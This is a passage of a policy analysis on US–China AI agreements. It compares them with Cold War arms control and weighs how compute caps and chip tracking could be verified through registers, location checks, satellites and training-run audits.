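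The effect of the pressure is also hard to separate from the effect of the change in Soviet leader. The Soviet Union faced the same NATO missiles before and after 1985, but only Gorbachev agreed to remove the SS-20s. He might have had less to gain from a treaty if NATO had not deployed its missiles, and the missiles might have stayed in place under another Soviet leader.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted until August 2019. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and eventually withdrew. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, had built large numbers of the missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having.

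### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

The closest precedent for chip controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep arms, nuclear materials and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc, and it lasted until 1994. It had no treaty and worked by consensus, so one member could hold up a decision. For several years in the 1950s, its members applied stricter limits to China than to the Soviet Union.

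CoCom seems to have slowed Soviet computing. Soviet engineers could not import large numbers of Western computers, so they obtained an IBM machine through Poland and copied it. IBM began delivering its System/360 in 1965. The first Soviet-bloc copies appeared in 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. When copying Western chips, Soviet engineers also rounded the spacing between pins from a tenth of an inch (2.54 millimetres) to 2.5 millimetres, which made their chips unsellable abroad.

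The embargo doesn't account for the whole Soviet delay in computing. Central planning gave Soviet factories little reason to make reliable computers, and the decision to copy IBM committed them to following it. Nobody can observe how far behind the Soviet Union would have been without controls, and the same is true of China's AI models.

Smuggling was also a problem during the Cold War. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied machine tools and controllers that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. The sale became known only after the machines were in use. Soviet submarines had already been getting quieter, so experts disagreed about how much difference the machines made, but the case shows why a few forbidden deliveries can matter. AI chips are different because a developer needs thousands of them.

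There is little sign that the embargo prevented arms talks. Washington and Moscow negotiated every agreement described above while it was in force, and none of the agreements depended on lifting it. This is some evidence that Washington does not have to choose between export controls and engagement. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Soviet negotiators were discussing missiles and test sites, while China's complaint in AI talks is about chips, which determine who is ahead.

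An American attempt to use trade as leverage in the same period went badly. In 1974 Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms unless it let people, above all Jews, emigrate freely. Soviet leaders had been making concessions quietly and did not want to make them publicly under an American law, so they rejected the trade agreement the following January. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, though it later rose again. China could react similarly to a public list of what it must do to get chips.

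Selling to the Soviet Union did not reliably produce restraint. Trade grew during the friendlier years of the early 1970s, but so did both countries' arsenals. In those years the United States allowed the sale of more than 160 precision grinders for making tiny ball bearings. American critics later said the grinders had helped make Soviet missiles more accurate, which others disputed.

China has sometimes linked trade to security talks more directly. In 2024, it broke off nuclear talks with the United States. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, attributes this to arms sales to Taiwan and increased trade restrictions, but other accounts mention only Taiwan.

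### Did the scientists matter?

American and Soviet scientists met regularly from 1957 at the Pugwash conferences. Two scholars have made the best-known arguments that this contact affected policy.

The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in a 1992 article that the idea of arms control was an American invention. Around 1960, strategists and scientists at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation worked out that enemies could both benefit from making a surprise attack less tempting, even if they kept most of their weapons. Some of them joined Kennedy's government, and others explained the idea to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and similar meetings. Adler saw the ABM Treaty as the main result.

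American arguments may have persuaded Soviet leaders to limit missile defences. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that such defences would make the arms race worse. Kosygin was indignant that anyone could object to defence, but five years later his government signed a treaty based on McNamara's reasoning. By then, however, the United States was building its own missile defence with better technology. Soviet leaders could have signed simply to stop it, without accepting any American theory.

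Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) used Soviet records and interviews to trace how particular ideas passed from scientists to leaders. He found that outsiders had great difficulty reaching anyone powerful in the Soviet system, but that a leader who was persuaded could change policy quickly. In the more open American system, outsiders could get a hearing more easily but had more trouble getting a decision.

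Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985. The following year one of his advisers, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, arranged for a private American environmental group to install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Soviet governments had resisted foreign monitors for decades, but a group of scientists got them admitted within months. The visit helped show that Moscow might accept inspections, but it did not end testing. Reagan refused to join the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed tests in February 1987.

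Scientists may also have helped bring about the INF Treaty. Gorbachev had refused to sign it unless Reagan also limited his missile defence programme. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently freed from internal exile, argued at a meeting in Moscow that Gorbachev should drop this condition. Gorbachev did so two weeks later, but some of his political advisers were also recommending it.

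Sceptics think Soviet economic decline explains more than the scientists' influence does. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that the country was falling behind and could no longer afford the rivalry, so any sensible leader would have looked for a way out. On that view, scientists supplied the details of a retreat that was coming anyway. But economic decline explains Gorbachev's wish to cut spending better than his decision to let foreigners monitor a nuclear test site. The scientists probably influenced the terms of the agreements more than they influenced whether the leaders wanted them.

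Friendly contact with Soviet scientists could also mislead Americans, because it revealed little about the scientists' work. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, discussed the Sverdlovsk deaths with Soviet doctors in the 1980s and found it plausible that infected meat had caused them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and showed that the anthrax had come from the military site. Some of the Soviet Union's leading biologists had meanwhile been promoting the secret biological weapons programme.

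Evangelista's finding suggests looking at who attends the AI dialogues and whom they can reach. One Chinese scientist whom Xi trusts could matter more than a joint statement with dozens of signatures. That scientist would still need a leader who already had some reason to listen, as Velikhov did.

### The end of New START

Late Cold War treaties led to deep cuts. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons. It allowed each country to deploy 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers.

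New START weakened before it ended. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 because of American support for Ukraine, and both countries stopped exchanging data. According to FAS, American officials still judged that Russia had stayed close to the limits, though it may have gone slightly over the warhead limit in 2024. They based this judgment on satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors.

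In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump said he wanted a better treaty. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. The expiry left the two countries with no binding limit on their strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. FAS estimates that each could nearly double its deployed arsenal by adding warheads to the missiles and bombers it already has, but thinks this very unlikely.

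American policy has since been mixed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon was planning in August to put more emphasis on smaller nuclear weapons for regional wars, which could reduce the pressure to build more long-range ones. In October, Balzer argued in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (2026) that the administration would be right to put more warheads on its missiles.

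On 19 November, Trump and Xi discussed "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen and also met Putin. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." They announced no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

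China's position on nuclear weapons may be the most useful current evidence about how it would treat a limit on AI. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. For years China has refused to discuss limits until the other two make deep cuts. Trump told Fox News before the talks that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 of his own. Xi did not repeat the demand for cuts in his statement on the day of the talks, but he didn't withdraw it either. If China were similarly behind in AI, it might make the same demand about chips.

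### What the cases have in common

The Cold War cases only partly fit the idea that rivals agree after a frightening crisis or once they are roughly equal.

| Agreement | Who was ahead | Recent crisis | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (refused) | United States, with the only bombs | World war and Hiroshima | Everything |
| Hotline and test ban, 1963 | United States | Cuba | Underground tests |
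| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Roughly equal | None as serious | More warheads on each missile |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unclear; the United States had already stopped | None | Secret production, with no inspectors to find it |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union in these missiles, roughly equal overall | High tension in 1983 | Missiles on ships and aircraft |

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not lead to an arms control agreement in 1946, and the United States had about seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when they agreed to the 1963 test ban. Equality between the two sides may matter more for limits on weapons than for warnings or testing rules. That would help explain why the AI talks have so far produced only an incident channel.

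The last column shows a more consistent pattern. When the two governments limited one activity, competition often moved to another that the agreement didn't cover. Negotiators left those gaps because one country was ahead in that activity or nobody could check compliance. For instance, an AI agreement that capped training compute might push developers to find methods that need less of it. Such an agreement could still gain time, as the ABM Treaty did.

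A handful of famous cases can't establish a rule. Writers remember them because they ended in a treaty or a spectacular failure, so the sample leaves out the many subjects on which governments never tried to agree. The cases also aren't independent, because they involved the same two countries and each negotiation built on earlier ones. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch talks are a single observation, which one large shock could have changed. They advise learning from how officials reasoned and what they misjudged, and giving less weight to how the talks ended. Groves's confidence about Soviet uranium, for example, gives Americans a reason to check whether they are underestimating Chinese chipmakers, though it doesn't prove that they are.

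## Whether an AI agreement could be checked

A government needs much less trust to limit its own AI if it can catch its rival cheating in time, so how far an agreement could go depends on how well each country could check the other. Each would have to find the other country's AI chips and then find out what they compute. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that governments could check some agreements today and could check rules on AI training after a few years of serious work.

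### What inspectors might learn

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals keep arming when a deal would leave both richer and no less safe. They find the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

In their model, one state may arm secretly while the other watches. Let s be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and m the chance that the watching state detects one that hasn't yet succeeded. The model assumes that everyone notices a success, so cheating comes to light with probability s + m(1 − s). Leaving out a discount for the future, a deal can deter cheating if

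v[s + m(1 − s)] ≥ g,

where v is the value that the two states save by not arming and g is what a cheat expects to gain after paying for the programme. Suppose that s is 0.1 and that spies and satellites alone give an m of 0.2. Cheating then comes to light 28% of the time. If inspectors raise m to 0.7, the figure is 73%, and a deal that saves far less can still deter cheating.

But inspectors may also learn things that would help their government win a war, so a country may refuse to let them in even if it is keeping to the agreement. Iraq obstructed weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never convinced the world that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, and that doubt contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its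 military weaknesses, and France would not accept general limits without them. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count. Coe and Vaynman also find this problem in almost every Cold War negotiation. The three arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

An inspector in an AI data centre might see model weights, unpublished training methods, customers' data or intelligence work. Even a list of sites and chip counts would help a rival choose targets for the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. AI is also harder to monitor than the weapons in the model, because a company could build a far more capable system and use it internally for months without anyone outside noticing.

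### Telling one use from another

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine 24 military technologies that also have civilian uses. They ask how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the two versions look alike, and they learn more unrelated secrets when the technology is widespread.

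| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles: the easiest to limit | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they saw no wider military danger and expected inspections to reassure Moscow. Satellites were a much harder case. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons, and the Americans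 struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle wasn't such a weapon.

Vaynman and Volpe expect an AI agreement to be as difficult to check as one on anti-satellite weapons. Inspectors would probably have to read a system's code to learn whether it was military, and the code could reveal much else. They suggest agreeing on how countries behave instead of what they may build, though a government would then discover a violation only after the damage was done.

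This argument is strong against a treaty on military AI but weaker against a cap on all large training runs, because inspectors would only need to tell large runs from small ones. Harack and colleagues likewise expect that rules on computing in data centres will become checkable, while detailed rules for AI weapons will remain very difficult to check. A general cap would still bring inspectors close to military secrets if armed forces trained models in the buildings being inspected, so Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment.

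### Are AI chips like enriched uranium?

Supporters of chip controls often compare AI chips to nuclear technology. In January 2026 Amodei said selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April, Patel compared compute to enriched uranium, which also has good and bad uses. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and said the same logic would apply to ordinary processors, memory chips and electricity. Patel replied that the US government already restricts the technology for making the most advanced memory.

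The comparison works well for supply because so few companies are involved. Besides TSMC and ASML, the main ones are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

The comparison with nuclear inspections works badly for checking how AI chips are used. An inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and so how close it is to bomb material, but a chip that has just trained a dangerous model looks the same as one that has been recommending films. Nuclear material also has few uses, while banks, hospitals and armies all use AI chips. As methods improve, developers need ever fewer chips to build a model with a given ability. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International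 AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the nuclear agency's tools one by one, which is more useful than accepting or rejecting the whole comparison.

### Finding the chips

A chip register would record the owner and location of every AI chip and expose new chips that never reached a declared site. No international register exists, but Epoch AI has assembled part of one from public sources. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% to particular data centres. They think that investigators could trace much of the rest but that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a million would be more than enough for a secret programme. The register would also miss Huawei's chips unless China let inspectors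 into SMIC's factories.

Location checks would show whether a registered chip had moved. In one version, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The method can't locate chips that are switched off or disconnected, and a smuggler who copied a chip's secret identifying key could answer from somewhere else.

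CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, finds that such checks would be affordable and produce useful leads about smuggling, but that they have significant shortcomings. It recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads.

Part of the technology is already in use. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. A year later it said that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the tool to confirm where their chips are, so that the Commerce Department could audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make location checks compulsory. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially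 infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

Chinese officials have treated such features as a threat. In July 2025, two months after American lawmakers introduced the bill, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking and remote-shutdown features in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, points out that the bill does not require a kill switch. This is unlikely to reassure Beijing, since the bill doesn't forbid one either. China also has no good way to check for itself because, as Harack and colleagues explain, nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without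 destroying it. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei's chips.

Satellites can look for data centres without the cooperation of the country they observe. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large water chillers, which few buildings of its size have. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can find largely on that test, and note that intelligence agencies may do better.

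Electricity records have similar limits. AI data centres use a lot of power at a steady rate day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. A site with 100 chips uses no more power than many of the world's millions of medium-sized businesses. A foreign government would also need to get the records from the local power company.

How much these gaps matter depends on the rule. Various proposals would cap the total number of calculations used to train a model, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, about 40% of its maximum, a secret data centre would break the caps in roughly these times.

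| Secret data centre | Could satellites find it? | Cap of 10²⁴ | Cap of 10²⁵ | Cap of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | Probably not | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Usually, unless someone has disguised it | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | Yes, and it would be hard to disguise | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Satellites could therefore help a lot with the loosest cap. They would be little help with the cap of 10²⁴ in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, because a data centre too small to find could exceed it within a month. The draft would also have inspectors monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and no known method can reliably find a secret group that small.

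### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors in a declared data centre could count the chips, check how they are connected and install tamper-proof cameras. Such access has precedents. American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher (2026) adds in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, although none has ever done so. But watching the machines wouldn't show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

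Researchers have designed ways to check how a model was trained without showing it to inspectors. During training, the developer saves regular snapshots of the model and gives inspectors a short code calculated from each one. The code reveals nothing about the model, but the developer can't later substitute a different snapshot, because its code wouldn't match. Inspectors then pick stretches of the training at random, and a secure computer repeats the calculations from one snapshot to see whether they produce the next. If the developer had falsified 1% of the stretches, repeating 300 would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one.

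Both countries would have to trust the computer that repeats the computation. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that the two governments would build and guard together. AI chips also don't always give exactly the same result twice, so inspectors would need to tell harmless variation from cheating.

A developer could also run a job on the same chips and leave it out of the records. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose using power meters to estimate how much computing a site has done, then checking whether the declared jobs add up to that amount. They also propose tapping the cables between chips and comparing the traffic with what the developer declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group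 of chips, as evidence for later checks.

Most of these methods are still designs or small trials. Some leading AI chips already have confidential computing, which lets two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the result. Amodo, which builds verification hardware, is setting up a trial of repeated calculations and network taps on one rack of H200s, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a government-funded team that tries to defeat verification methods on H100 servers and publishes both failures and successes.

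Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical methods until research is much further along. Harack and colleagues think developers could build and install monitoring devices outside the chips after perhaps only several months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would take years to design and spread. The outside devices look more promising for an agreement between rivals because they can be simple enough for both countries to inspect, and some could go into existing data centres.

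Even a complete record would show only that a developer had followed the rule as written. Someone would still have to show that staying under a cap on calculations, or passing a safety test, made the model safe.

### Relying on people

Large AI projects employ many people, any of whom might reveal cheating. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary spying the most readily available methods because they need no new technology. In principle, these can uncover every kind of cheating, including secret data centres. How well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

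Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to push frontier AI forward, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. He suggests offering whistleblowers and their families asylum, and paying rewards like those of the US financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to create a similar programme for people who report chip smuggling (Fang, 2026, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*).

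The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely secret for years despite its huge staff, so it would be risky to rely only on insiders to report violations. A Chinese engineer would probably also risk more by talking than an American would, so Washington might find whistleblower programmes less reassuring than Beijing would. And if AI systems take over most AI research, a secret project will need fewer people.

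### Why checking gets harder with time

Better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable AI system with fewer chips. Suppose, for illustration, that the number needed falls by two-thirds every year. A project that takes 100,000 chips now would take fewer than 4,000 in three years, which is probably too few for satellites to find. The agreement would have to keep lowering its cap, and each lower cap would be harder to check.

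Governments could try to restrict the research behind these improvements, but much of it leaves little trace. According to a study Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the new techniques in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to find out which were worth using. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on research, from reviews of companies' code to sting operations, but says that some aren't ready and others might be undesirable.

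Developers may also learn to train one model across many sites without losing much efficiency. Harack and colleagues assume they will, and conclude that inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each could do the work of one huge data centre without any being easy to spot from above.

A trained model's weights are even harder to control, because anyone who has them can copy them in secret. American and Soviet inspectors could watch a missile being destroyed and know that it was gone. An AI developer might prove that it had wiped a particular computer, but it could not prove that no other copy existed. An agreement can therefore restrict future models more effectively than existing ones.

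A pause would also become harder to sustain over time if chip factories kept running. *Agreements Have a Clock* models this with two countries, one six months behind the other. In its main example, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. After two years of a joint pause, it would have enough additional chips to catch up in less than six months if it cheated. The leader would have less time to respond, so it would need closer monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last about 32 months, but if it were twice as expensive, the agreement would not be worth starting.

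Those figures depend on invented values for each country's gains and on the assumption that compute doubles every six months. The general point is convincing and is a good reason to limit chip production during a long pause.

### What governments could check today

Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of agreement by how well governments could check them now and after five years of serious effort. The list below ranks agreements from easiest to hardest to check, drawing on those ratings and on the strengths and weaknesses of the methods above.

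| Agreement | How well governments could check it today | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| A joint research project | Well, since both take part | Separate work at home |
| No open weights for dangerous models | Well, since publication is public | Private copies; they would also learn of a breach too late to undo it |
| Warnings about accidents and shared test methods | Partly | Anything a government leaves out |
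| Safety tests before release | Partly, by testing the released model | Models that a company uses only internally |
| A cap on the very largest training runs | Partly, with satellites and spies | Disguised sites and undeclared work at known ones |
| A low cap on all training | Poorly | Small data centres |
| A ban on some AI research | Poorly | Small experiments |
| Rules for military AI | Very poorly | Almost everything |

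Washington and Beijing have agreed on an incident channel, which is near the top of this list. It is partly checkable, because a government that hides an accident may be found out later. Bessent says Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans in charge of military decisions. That promise is at the bottom of the list, and neither government could check whether the other was keeping it.

The agreements that would do most to slow the race are in the lower half of the table. If Harack and colleagues are right, five years of serious work could move caps on training higher up the table. Each government could start on much of that work alone by paying for trials of monitoring devices and keeping better track of its own chips. If they wait until they want a pause, they may have to accept one they can't check or spend years building the equipment first.
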